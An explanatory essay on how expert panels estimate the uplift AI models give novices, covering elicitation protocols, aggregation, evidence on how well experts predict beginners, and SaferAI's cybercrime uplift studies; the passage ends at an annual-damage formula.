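# Expert estimates of how much AI models improve the performance of people with little training

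## What uplift is and how experts are asked to estimate it

Uplift is how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task, compared with a stated alternative such as access to the internet alone. Most interest in uplift comes from AI safety, where the tasks are dangerous and the people are often novices, meaning they have little or no training in the task. AI companies have based safety commitments on uplift (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*). OpenAI, for example, promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats.

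Experiments can measure uplift directly, but they are slow and few have been run. Researchers therefore also ask panels of experts for numerical estimates, using a fixed procedure called structured expert elicitation, and combine the answers into one figure with a range.

The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of the disagreements: the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute means help to people who want to do harm, and OpenAI has used the word for differences between model versions. The guidelines avoid it as a label because it presupposes that AI helps. Under the definition above, uplift can also be zero or negative.

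### One effect, three numbers

In a made-up example, suppose 5% of novices complete a task with only the internet, and 25% would complete it if they also had an AI model. Strictly, uplift compares the same people in both conditions, but nobody can attempt a task for the first time twice. An experiment therefore has to compare two groups that random assignment has made roughly alike.

In this example, the model raises the success rate from 5% to 25%, which is a gain of 20 percentage points or a ratio of 5. The gain can also be measured in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, without the model and 0.25/0.75, or about 0.333, with it, so the odds ratio is about 6.3. All three measures describe the same result, but they give different predictions when applied to people with a different baseline, the success rate without AI.

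| Baseline | With a gain of 20 points | With a ratio of 5 | With an odds ratio of 6.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 5% | 6% |
| 5% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 100% | 61% |

Organisers need to say which measure they want. Suppose an expert expects the success rate to rise from 5% to 25%. If the expert writes "5", meaning a fivefold gain, where the organisers expect percentage points, the answer is a quarter of the correct figure, 20. Asking for both success rates is better still, because anyone can calculate all three measures from them.

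Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio, partly because it has no units and so allows comparison between tasks. The ratio is infinite when nobody succeeds unaided, and they treat that as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. This inference seems unreliable in small trials. If 2% of novices can do the task unaided, a comparison group of 20 will contain no successes about two-thirds of the time, and the ratio will be infinite even though some novices could already do the task without the model. The ratio also doesn't show how many more people succeed. Among 1,000 people who try, a fivefold rise from 5% to 25% means 200 more successes, while a fivefold rise from 0.01% to 0.05% means less than one.

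### Why researchers want estimates

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures uplift. It is usually a randomized controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign some participants to use the AI model and others to work without it (the control group). They can then attribute the difference in results to the model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. The studies the interviewees discussed ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

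The main problem is that a large trial can take months to plan, run and analyse, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, while models advance from week to week. The model may even change during the study. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone working on a cybersecurity study who saw the model begin to refuse more requests after an update and could no longer get the earlier version. Researchers also cannot simply rerun a trial on the next model, because they need new participants each time.

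Benchmarks, which test a model alone on a fixed set of questions, are quick and cheap by comparison. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* stresses that a high score does not imply that the model's users do better. A beginner has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and carry out the work. The inference gap is the difference between what a test of a model shows and what people could do with that model in practice.

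One could try to bridge the gap with statistics. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression of the form

$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n$$

in which $U$ is the uplift ratio, each $BM$ is a model's score on one benchmark, and each coefficient $\beta$ expresses how far a change in that score shifts uplift. Past trials have to supply the coefficients, and there are hardly any. Their own review of public evaluations on harmful tasks has nine entries. Only five of these come with a ratio, and the tasks differ. Nobody can fit a trustworthy equation with several benchmarks to that.

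Researchers therefore have to rely on expert estimates where data are missing. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, say that expert judgement should never replace empirical data and should be used only where data are insufficient and the chances of getting more are limited. Novice uplift on dangerous tasks mostly meets that condition. Researchers cannot let people attempt the real task, and even a trial of a harmless substitute may test a model that users have already stopped using.

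### Wording the question

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) recommends that questions specify details such as the time, place, units and method of measurement. It also recommends asking "how many out of 100" rather than asking for a bare probability, because people misread it less often. A usable question about uplift might be: "Of 100 adults who have never managed a server, how many would get a broken web server working again within four hours if they had the internet and a particular AI model? How many would do so with the internet alone?"

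Every part of that question can change the answer. For example, "never managed a server" doesn't specify how well these adults use AI. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for a novice who had never used AI tools, but possibly success for the same person after six months of practice. This also distinguishes how novices perform with a model today from how they would perform a few years after its release, two questions that people tend to confuse.

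The question needs to specify the model as carefully as the person. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, notes that people with several models may do better because they can use one to check another's work, and that safeguards may lower performance when a model refuses a request or gives a harmless but useless reply. An expert who imagines a model without safeguards is therefore answering a different question from one who imagines the public product. The word "had" is also ambiguous, because some people with access to a model barely use it, while trials normally count everyone randomly assigned access, whether or not they use it.

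The comparison with "the internet alone" has become hard to define now that everyday software includes AI. "Back into service" also needs a test that someone could apply. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the definition of uplift should follow from an explicit model of the risk, and recommends several well-defined measures of success at key points in the work rather than a single verdict at the end.

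When the model in question does not exist yet, analysts can use the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). They first quantify the risk as it would be with little or no AI, then ask experts how the parts of that estimate would change given a model with stated benchmark results. The experts thus use judgement to estimate the link that the regression would have estimated from data.

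### From private estimates to a final answer

Hemming and colleagues next recruit a panel, aiming for 10 to 20 people to allow for dropouts, though they cite evidence of only minor gains beyond 6 to 12. Age, years of experience, publications and peer recommendations are poor guides to who will estimate well. Past performance on closely related questions is the best guide, but organisers rarely have a record of it. The usual advice is therefore to recruit people who understand the question and differ in background and speciality.

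Each expert then answers alone. In the format that Hemming and colleagues describe, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order, and then states how sure they are, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the two limits. The limits come first because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

Since one expert may be 60% sure of a range and another 90%, the analyst rescales all the ranges to a common level. With best guess $B$, limits $L$ and $U$, stated confidence $C$ and target confidence $S$, the new limits are

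$$B - (B - L)\cdot\frac{S}{C} \quad\text{and}\quad B + (U - B)\cdot\frac{S}{C}.$$

Suppose an expert's best guess is that 20 novices in 100 would succeed, and the expert is 60% confident that the number is between 10 and 40. To stretch this range to 90% confidence, the analyst multiplies each limit's distance from the best guess by 1.5 (90 divided by 60), which gives limits of 5 and 50. The method is crude, and the analyst has to cut off any limit that falls below 0 or above 100. Hemming and colleagues use it mainly so that experts can compare their ranges, and experts who think their stretched range is wrong can change it later.

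The panel then sees everyone's estimates under code names and discusses them, after which each expert privately gives a second and final answer. Hemming and colleagues give an example in which experts estimated the density of starfish on an Australian reef. One expert's first estimate was far above the rest, probably because of a mistake or a misreading, and it raised the group's mean to 10.16, although everyone else had answered 0.50 or lower. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, which was still more than twice the true value of 0.14.

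### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

The steps above are those of the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a modified form of the Delphi method, which dates from the 1940s. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) describes both. In a traditional Delphi exercise, the participants never meet or learn one another's names. They send in estimates, often with written comments, and a facilitator shares everyone's answers with the group. Participants may then revise their estimates. Two or three rounds are typical, though some organisers continue until the answers stop changing. The result is usually the mean or median of the last round's estimates.

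Like Delphi, IDEA starts with private estimates and gives the experts feedback, but it also has them debate one another. A facilitator guides the debate with questions such as what could make the true value very high or very low. The discussion is meant to clear up misreadings and share evidence, not to reach agreement. The experts then make a second round of estimates, which a formula combines. IDEA also prescribes how to ask for numbers, unlike Delphi, which organisers also use for qualitative questions.

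Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that a single discussion stage makes a standard Delphi process more accurate. But people who have talked to each other no longer make independent errors, and Hanea and colleagues found little evidence on how this drawback compares with the benefit of discussion when groups estimate uncertain quantities. They also knew of no well-powered experiment that compared the established protocols with each other. The evidence for using some structure is stronger. Wintle and colleagues report an experiment with 227 participants in which Delphi groups came closer to the truth than groups that simply talked face to face.

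### Calibration and the combined figure

An expert's range is useful only if the expert is well calibrated, meaning that their 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time, their 70% ranges about 70% of the time, and so on. Checking this takes a series of questions whose answers the organisers know or will learn, called seed questions. Some protocols also give more weight to experts who do better on them. According to Wintle and colleagues, people's 90% ranges on such questions typically contain the right answer half the time or less, which is one reason to let experts choose their own level of confidence. Well-calibrated experts can still give ranges too wide to be useful, such as 0 to 100 novices out of 100, which always contains the truth.

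The last step is aggregation, which combines the experts' answers into one. For example, three experts might put the success rate of novices with AI at 2%, 10% and 60%.

- The mean is 24%. It gives the high estimate a lot of influence, which is right if that expert knows something and wrong if they misread the question.
- The median, the middle value, is 10%. It would be the same if the highest estimate were 15% or 95%.
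- The geometric mean of odds is about 13%. The three estimates correspond to odds of 0.020, 0.111 and 1.5. Multiplied together and reduced to their cube root, these give odds of 0.150, which is a probability of 13%. A single estimate of exactly zero would drag the whole result to zero.

The same three answers can therefore give an overall estimate of 10% or 24%, so the organisers should choose the rule for combining them before they see the estimates. Wintle and colleagues find that the mean and median often perform about equally well. They suggest the median for skewed estimates, and the mean or the geometric mean of odds when the extreme answers may be informative.

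Average uplift also depends on whether the ratios are calculated before or after averaging. If the same three experts put the baseline at 1%, 5% and 20%, their ratios are 2, 2 and 3, with a mean of 2.3. Dividing their mean estimate of success with AI by their mean baseline gives 2.8.

Most users of IDEA combine experts' ranges by averaging the lower limits, the best guesses and the upper limits separately. If the three experts gave ranges of 1–3%, 8–12% and 50–70%, the group's range would run from about 20% to 28%, which would look precise but contain none of the three best guesses. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that this method did poorly in some large studies compared with averaging whole probability distributions, and they advise organisers to publish the individual estimates next to the combined one.

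### Two assumptions

None of this helps unless the experts know about the quantity they are estimating. For uplift, that quantity is how well beginners perform with and without AI, not how hard the task is for a professional or how good the model's answers look to one. Wintle and colleagues observe that experts judge well where the task is regular and feedback is constant, as in weather forecasting, but that their performance drops surprisingly fast outside their own narrow field. A virologist or a security engineer may rarely see a beginner work with an AI model and learn the result.

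The other assumption is that the experts' errors are largely independent. If so, and if some experts guess too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel, and the average of nine estimates has about a third of the typical error of one. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the experts share. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds always fall between the lowest and the highest estimate, so if the true success rate in the example were 1%, none of the three would equal it.

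## How well experts predict beginners: evidence from exams, training and nuclear plants

Estimates of uplift assume that experts know how beginners perform. Researchers tested similar assumptions in psychology experiments, school exams and simulated nuclear accidents long before the question came up for AI. They asked experts to predict how other people would perform, then measured how those people did.

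An expert may know that beginners find one task harder than another without knowing whether 5% or 50% of them can do the harder one. Uplift depends on the actual success rates, so ranking tasks correctly by difficulty is not enough to estimate it.

### The curse of expertise

In 1999 Pamela Hinds published experiments on how well people with different levels of skill predict beginners' performance. Participants estimated how long someone who had never used a mobile phone would take to do simple tasks on it, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. According to OpenSesame, an online-course company, experts underestimated how long beginners needed, and the error grew with expertise. Hinds called this the curse of expertise.

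Hinds also tried to improve the experts' predictions by having them recall learning the skill themselves and by giving them a list of problems that beginners commonly meet. Neither method helped. The experts misjudged how hard each step was to learn. They had not simply forgotten some of the steps, because they divided the task into as many steps as beginners did.

These predictions were about time, but when a task has a deadline, an expert who misjudges how long beginners take will also misjudge how many succeed. Suppose beginners need three to six hours to repair a web server, and an expert thinks they need one to three. If the limit is four hours, the expert will predict that everyone succeeds, but many will run out of time.

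People can develop this kind of bias without years of training. In the four experiments of *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (2023), participants studied trivia questions and estimated, over several rounds, what percentage of novices would know each answer. Learning the answers made their estimates less accurate. Pohl and Hell reported in 1996 that telling people to avoid the bias did not reduce it.

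Giving people measured results may work better than warning them. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) told people how long a task had actually taken, which improved their predictions in all three experiments. In one experiment, people in places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades learned other people's average time before making a prediction. These weren't experts judging beginners, so the result doesn't show that the remedy would have worked on Hinds's participants. But it differs from the two remedies Hinds tried, since a list of common problems doesn't tell an expert how much time those problems add.

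### Judging exam questions

Many exam boards set pass marks with the Angoff method, which dates from 1971 and relies on experts to predict how weak candidates will perform. For each question on the test, every judge on a panel of subject experts estimates what percentage of barely competent candidates, meaning those who only just deserve to pass, would answer correctly. A judge who finds this difficult can imagine 100 such candidates and estimate how many would get the question right.

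The procedure can be very similar to the IDEA protocol. *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* describes vocational exams for which judges make their first estimates alone at home, discuss the questions at a meeting and can then estimate again.

The organisers then add up each judge's estimates and average the totals across judges, as *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* explains. If judge $j$ thinks that a barely competent candidate has probability $p_{ij}$ of answering question $i$ correctly, the pass mark for $n$ questions and $J$ judges is

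$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij}.$$

For example, if a judge gives three questions probabilities of 90%, 60% and 40%, that judge's pass mark is 1.9 out of 3. Suppose the true figures are 80%, 50% and 30%. The judge's estimates are in the right order and correlate perfectly with the true figures, but each is 10 percentage points too high. On a 50-question test, the same error would make the pass mark five marks too high.

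In *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, Impara and Plake (1998) asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to predict how their own students, 724 in all, would do on a 50-question science test, then compared the predictions with the real results. The teachers predicted the performance of the whole group better than that of the borderline students, but they were not very accurate for either.

This seems like a fairly favourable test of expert judgement, because the teachers knew the subject and the students, and had presumably seen many of those students' earlier answers. They did worse on borderline students, which is a bad sign for questions about uplift, because experts also have to imagine a specific kind of person when they make estimates about a "novice".

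In a 1997 study by the same two researchers, teachers could estimate the relative difficulty of questions very well but not the absolute difficulty. In 1993, Shepard, Glaser, Linn and Bohrnstedt had found that judges' estimates for a US national assessment were inconsistent, especially for easy and hard questions, and concluded that the method was fundamentally flawed.

However, judges do not always rank questions very well. Hoffman and colleagues (2010) gave judges a rating scale that included questions of known difficulty as reference points. Even with this help, the correlation between the judges' average ratings and the real difficulty of the questions ranged from 0.65 to 0.73. The ratings therefore accounted for roughly 42% to 53% of the variation in difficulty (the square of the correlation).

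One defence of the Angoff method is that a pass mark adds up a judge's estimates for many questions, so the errors partly cancel unless the estimates are all too high or all too low. An uplift question often concerns a single task, so no other errors can offset an error in that estimate.

### Predicting control-room crews

Nuclear safety analysts estimate the risk of an accident by combining the chances that equipment fails with the chances that people make mistakes. For each important task, they need a human error probability, the chance that control room operators fail to do it correctly and in time. Serious accidents are too rare for analysts to calculate these probabilities from past cases, so they use a family of methods called human reliability analysis (HRA), which mix standard error rates with their own judgement.

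In some of these methods, the analyst multiplies a standard error rate by factors for the conditions. If the standard rate is 1%, and the analyst judges that stress doubles it and confusing instruments multiply it by five, the result is 10%. In others, the analyst estimates the chance that the crew misjudges the situation and adds the chance that it makes a mistake in carrying out the response. ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) is closer to structured expert elicitation. A panel works out the ways a crew could fail, and its members estimate how likely each one is.

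*The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes the first major comparison of such predictions with the performance of real crews, run by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and organisations in other countries. Fourteen crews of licensed operators dealt with simulated accidents in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, one of which used two methods, predicted how often the crews would fail at each task. The staff who assessed the crews did not know the predictions.

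The two kinds of accident were a leak in a steam generator and a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. Each had a standard version and a harder one. The table gives results for three tasks, each under easier and harder conditions.

| Task | Conditions | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Close a backup valve within five minutes because a relief valve is still partly open | Indicator shows the relief valve open | 0 of 7 |
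| | Indicator wrongly shows it closed | 7 of 7 |
| Find and isolate the leaking steam generator in time | Standard leak | 1 of 14 |
| | Broken steam pipe as well, and no radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | Level indicators work | 0 of 10 |
| | Two of the three level indicators read too high | 7 of 10 |

The organisers made some scenarios unusually hard and set strict time limits, and crews that missed a limit often completed the task later. These failure rates are therefore not those of a working plant.

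Many teams greatly underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest tasks. One team estimated a 2.5% chance that a crew would fail to close the backup valve when the indicator was wrong. All seven crews failed, which would happen about six times in a trillion if the estimate were right and the crews' results were independent. Another team estimated a 2% chance that a crew would fail to find the leak in the harder version, but half the crews failed.

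Both teams had assumed that a crew following the right emergency procedure had nothing left to diagnose, so they counted only mistakes in carrying out the response. But the crews had to keep working out what was happening, sometimes from misleading instruments. Other teams described the difficulties correctly but did not raise their error probabilities to match. They were somewhat like the experts in Hinds's experiments, who knew the steps but not how hard the steps were.

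Some errors went in the opposite direction. The seven crews that failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry had another 25 minutes to start it. Many analysts assumed that one failure made another more likely, and one team put the chance of a second failure at 31%. All seven crews succeeded. If the true failure rate were 31%, all seven would succeed about 7% of the time, so this result is much weaker evidence of a mistake than the seven failures with the backup valve.

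It is harder still to check predictions for easy tasks. For the water-supply accidents, the researchers assumed a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution for the failure rate before seeing any results. After $f$ failures among $n$ crews, this becomes a Beta($f+0.5$, $n-f+0.5$) distribution with mean

$$\frac{f+0.5}{n+1}.$$

When none of 10 crews fail, the mean estimate of the failure probability is about 4.5%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 17%, so predictions that differ several hundredfold can all fit the data. The simulator results are good evidence that analysts underestimated how often crews would fail on the hardest tasks, but they can't establish that the analysts' predictions for the easy tasks were accurate.

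### The right order, the wrong numbers

The analysts' combined predictions put the four hardest tasks in the steam-generator leak scenarios in the right order. But many individual teams got the order wrong, and some gave similar probabilities to tasks that no crew failed and tasks that most crews failed. For the water-supply accidents, even the combined predictions wrongly made the second chance to start emergency cooling look harder than the first.

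The order of difficulty treated as correct is partly a matter of judgement. Because there were so few crews, the NRC and its partners ranked difficulty by near misses and visible problems as well as by failures. This makes the comparison more informative but less objective than a simple count of failures would be.

The teams also disagreed widely about the probabilities. Even without the highest and lowest estimate for each task, the rest typically differed by a factor of about 100 in the leak scenarios and about 10 in the water-supply scenarios. No method was consistently too high or too low, so multiplying all the predictions by the same number could not correct them.

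A later US study with four crews had similar results, according to *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016). Analysts again tended to underestimate the chance of failure on the hardest tasks. Most of their predictions followed the observed order of difficulty, although some teams of analysts rated the second-hardest task as harder than the hardest. All nine teams correctly picked the easiest task, a standard leak, but their estimates of the chance of failing it differed by a factor of about 1,000. Four crews are too few to show which estimate was closest.

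Close agreement between experts also doesn't mean that they are right. The teams in the US study agreed especially well about a task that would arise only if the reactor shut down automatically. Eight of the nine gave probabilities within a factor of 10, and two gave the same figure. Every crew shut the reactor down by hand first, so the study provided no data for checking those estimates.

### Whether feedback helped

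The international study also offers some evidence about feedback. The analysts learned how the crews had handled the steam-generator leaks before predicting how they would handle the loss of water. The ATHEANA panel's probabilities for the leak scenarios had mostly been a poor match for the crews' performance. The panel used those results to adjust its view of the crews, and its next predictions were very close to what happened.

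The panel also had members with an unusual amount of relevant experience, including former operators and trainers. One former trainer gave estimates as the number of times crews had made a particular mistake in about 1,000 training runs, which is quite different from a reactor engineer judging how hard a procedure looks. The NRC and its partners doubted that a less qualified panel would do as well.

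The improvement cannot all be credited to feedback. Some other teams had also seen the earlier results but did worse in the second round. The disagreement between teams fell from a factor of about 100 to about 10, but the leak predictions covered several kinds of action, while the water-supply predictions all concerned one. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* adds that many teams may have used similar models for the later tasks, which would make their answers more alike whether or not they were accurate.

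### What carries over to uplift

On this evidence, an expert panel is probably better at predicting which tasks beginners will find hardest than how many beginners will succeed. Its judgments of difficulty can help in choosing tasks for a trial, but they don't show whether a model raises the success rate from 5% to 25% or from 0.5% to 2.5%.

If experts are too optimistic about beginners, they could still either overestimate or underestimate uplift. Suppose the true success rates are 5% without AI and 25% with it. An expert who overestimates both by 15 points will answer 20% and 40%. The estimated gain of 20 percentage points is right, but the estimated ratio is 2 instead of 5. An expert who is too optimistic only about unaided beginners will understate the uplift on both measures, and one who is too optimistic only about beginners with AI will overstate it. Organisers therefore need to check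 the two success rates separately wherever they can.

Giving experts measured results from similar tasks before they answer and recruiting people who have watched many beginners attempt such tasks also seem worthwhile. Judging by Hinds's experiments, a list of reasons why beginners fail is a poor substitute.

None of these experts had to predict a person working with an AI model, let alone one that changes. The teachers predicted students who worked alone, and the nuclear analysts predicted trained crews with written procedures that the analysts could read in advance. Someone who forecasts uplift, like the virologists who predicted how beginners would do in a laboratory, also has to guess what the beginner will ask, what the model will answer and whether the beginner will notice a mistake. The model might explain the step that experts wrongly think is easy, and the curse of expertise would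 then matter less. Or it might give a plausible wrong answer that a beginner would follow, though an expert would spot the mistake at once.

Feedback is also likely to go out of date faster for experts estimating the effect of AI models than for teachers. A teacher can use last year's results on a question to predict how this year's students will do. A trial of last year's AI model can still help experts predict how beginners perform unaided, but it may not help much in predicting how the same people would do with a new model.

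## Two studies of how much AI helps cybercriminals

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried to obtain expert estimates that stay useful when new models appear. In two studies of cybercrime, it asked experts about imaginary AI models, each defined by the hardest task it could solve on a benchmark. In principle, anyone can test a new model on the same benchmark and look up the experts' estimate for a model of that ability.

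*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which concerned a criminal group attacking a large American company. The experts estimated the group's chance of success at one step, making and deploying malicious software, if the earlier steps had worked. They were to assume that the group had full access to the AI model's abilities, so the model's safeguards played no part. SaferAI told them that the chance without AI was 25%, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

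The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle has a "first solve time", the time the fastest human team took to solve it. SaferAI chose five puzzles with times of 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. For each one, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest the model could solve.

SaferAI invited 20 experts in cybersecurity and AI, and 11 accepted. Two could not attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The workshop took place online and lasted two hours, with the experts in two groups. They had 15 minutes for each puzzle: seven and a half to read a description and make a first estimate, five to see and discuss their group's estimates, and two and a half to give a final answer.

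Murray and colleagues concluded that AI models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the group's chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. A model that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

### What the individual answers show

The paper's appendix lists the experts' separate estimates. For the 42-minute puzzle, the final answers were 45%, 41%, 35% and 45% in group A, and 27%, 28% and 28% in group B. The means are

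$$\text{A: } \frac{45+41+35+45}{4} = 41.5\%, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{27+28+28}{3} \approx 27.7\%, \qquad \text{all: } \frac{249}{7} \approx 35.6\%.$$

Group A therefore expected the model to add 16.5 percentage points to the 25% baseline, group B expected 2.7, and the panel as a whole expected 10.6. These increases would bring the totals to 1.66, 1.11 and 1.42 times the baseline, respectively.

The same calculation for all five puzzles gives the following means.

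| First solve time of the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28.3% | 27.0% | 27.7% |
| 42 minutes | 41.5% | 27.7% | 35.6% |
| 123 minutes | 39.0% | 30.0% | 35.4% |
| 244 minutes | 58.3% | 33.0% | 48.2% |
| 330 minutes | 71.7% | 38.0% | 58.2% |

Seven people answered for the first two puzzles but only five for the others, three in group A and two in group B.

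For the hardest puzzle, the five final answers were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. None falls within the paper's range of 40–65% for a model that solves the whole benchmark, because that range describes an average of two opposed opinions. The median, 70%, is also a poor summary because it depends on group A having one more member left than group B. It would fall to 54% if any one of group A's three experts had dropped out.

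Murray and colleagues also discarded two experts' answers after conversations following the workshop confirmed that the experts had misunderstood the question. The table probably leaves these two out, since seven experts finished and five have complete answers in it. It was reasonable to discard answers to the wrong question, but the organisers decided to do so after seeing the answers, and in a panel this small each removal can change the result. A short comprehension test before the first estimate would have been safer.

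A third expert may have misread the question at first. This person answered 75% for the easiest puzzle, while everyone else in the table answered 35% or less. That answer raised the panel's first mean from about 28% to 35%. After five minutes of discussion, the expert changed the answer to 30%.

### Why the two groups disagreed

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. They also thought the harder puzzles came close to the complexity of real attacks. Group B thought a puzzle is an isolated problem, whereas real malware involves many connected problems at once. They also thought few people know how to use an AI model effectively for this work.

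Both groups accepted, as the question required, that the model could solve the puzzle. They disagreed about the inference gap, and much of the disagreement was about the criminals. Group A's argument depends on the criminals being able to do little without AI, and group B's depends on them using AI badly. Both could be right, because people with few skills have the most to gain from a model but may also use it worst.

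It is hard to tell whether the groups held different views from the start or formed them through discussion. Their final answers for the easiest puzzle were almost the same. They first diverged in their initial estimates for the 42-minute puzzle, which averaged 43.0% in group A and 27.4% in group B. The experts had not yet discussed that puzzle, but each group had already spent five minutes discussing the previous one. From the third puzzle on, the two remaining members of group B gave identical final answers for every puzzle. One of them wrote that the discussion had made them think more about whether a puzzle resembled a real network and less about whether it was hard. The panel's estimates are therefore closer to two independent opinions than to seven.

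Murray and colleagues suggest that group B's estimates could represent the least uplift one should expect, but that doesn't follow from group B having given the lower of two opinions. The true uplift could be lower still if, for example, criminals waste time on a model's bad advice.

The experts may also have disagreed partly because they understood the question differently. During the workshop, they asked how strong the company's defences were, how much time the criminals had, how well the criminals used AI, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that the experts were making slightly different assumptions.

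The experts also doubted that first solve time was a good measure of difficulty, because a tedious puzzle can take a long time without being hard. One expert's estimate was 45% for the 42-minute puzzle but 40% for the 123-minute one, because they thought the slower puzzle needed less creativity.

### The supplied baseline and the order of the puzzles

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, a bias called anchoring. In the pilot, everyone saw the 25% baseline first. Some answers, such as 25.1% and 25.5%, look as if the expert started from that baseline and added a little.

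Giving every expert the same baseline is useful because differences between their answers then reflect different views about AI, not about unaided criminals. But if the baseline is wrong, it introduces an error into the estimates that nobody can correct afterwards. Suppose the true figure was 10%. The panel's 35.6% for the 42-minute puzzle might then mean a gain of about 26 points. Or the experts might have been estimating a gain of 11 points, and would have answered about 21% if SaferAI had told them 10%.

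The baseline also affected how at least one expert pictured the criminals. The expert reasoned that a group with a 25% chance of success probably had the skills tested by the easiest puzzle, and so would gain little from a model that could solve it. With a baseline of 5%, the expert might have imagined less skilled criminals and predicted more uplift. SaferAI could have measured this effect by giving different baselines to different experts.

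The puzzles always came in order of increasing difficulty, and some participants said this inclined them to raise their estimate each time. Estimates should rise anyway if each model is more capable than the last, so the pilot can't show how much of the increase came from the order. The experts didn't always raise their estimates, though. Of the five who answered for both the 42-minute and the 123-minute puzzles, two lowered their final estimates, one kept the same figure and two raised theirs. Showing the puzzles in random order would help, as would asking each expert about only one level of ability.

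### Reading the curve for newer models

In theory, the pilot's results can be applied to later models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved 55% of the 37 Cybench puzzles on which Anthropic tested it. It solved about 99% of those with a first solve time under 21 minutes, 50% of those between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% of the rest.

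The pilot's estimates depend on the hardest puzzle that a model can solve, which isn't obvious here. If the model has to succeed almost every time, that puzzle's first solve time is somewhere below 21 minutes, and the panel's estimate is between 28% and 36%. If the model's overall score is instead converted into a position on the list of puzzles, from easiest to hardest, the first solve time is 45 minutes and the estimate is about 36%. Criminals can run a model many times, so occasional success on the hardest puzzles might be enough for them, which would justify a higher estimate.

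Models have advanced a great deal since then, so the top of the curve now matters more. For a model that solves every puzzle, the panel's mean estimate for the hardest one implies a 58% chance of success, 2.3 times the baseline. This is weak evidence about what criminals can do today, because the five panelists were guessing about models that nobody had yet used, and their two groups, taken separately, would give 72% and 38%.

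The benchmark also stops distinguishing between models at this point, since all those that can solve every puzzle receive the same estimate, however much they differ. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues note that scores can approach the maximum because developers trained models on the benchmark's data, in which case the scores exaggerate what the models can do elsewhere. The 25% baseline describes criminals without AI facing earlier defences. If companies now use AI to defend themselves, the chance of success could be lower than the curve implies, even if the experts judged the models perfectly.

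### From one step to a whole attack

SaferAI's larger study, published in December 2025, covered nine kinds of attack from beginning to end. Human experts estimated the effect of AI on only one of them, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, in which criminals encrypt the company's data and demand payment. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They made two rounds of estimates in their own time. Between the rounds, superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, led an online discussion.

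This was much more work than the pilot. Experts had to estimate ten quantities for the attack at five levels of AI ability, so each round required 50 best guesses, each with a range and a stated confidence. According to the methodology paper, assessing one attack can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

The instructions were also more precise. A model's "hardest task" now meant one that it solved more than nine times in ten, along with all easier tasks, while it usually failed at harder ones. Real models don't fit this definition exactly. For some estimates, SaferAI used a second benchmark, BountyBench, which contains real security flaws, and ranked its 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. The best result that SaferAI knew of came from an OpenAI model that had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up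 to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so Murray and colleagues treated the OpenAI model as a hypothetical one that could solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

To calculate the expected damage in a year, SaferAI multiplied the number of criminal groups $N$, the number of attacks each group attempts $A$, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage $D$ from each success:

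$$\text{annual damage} = N \times A \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n) \times D.$$

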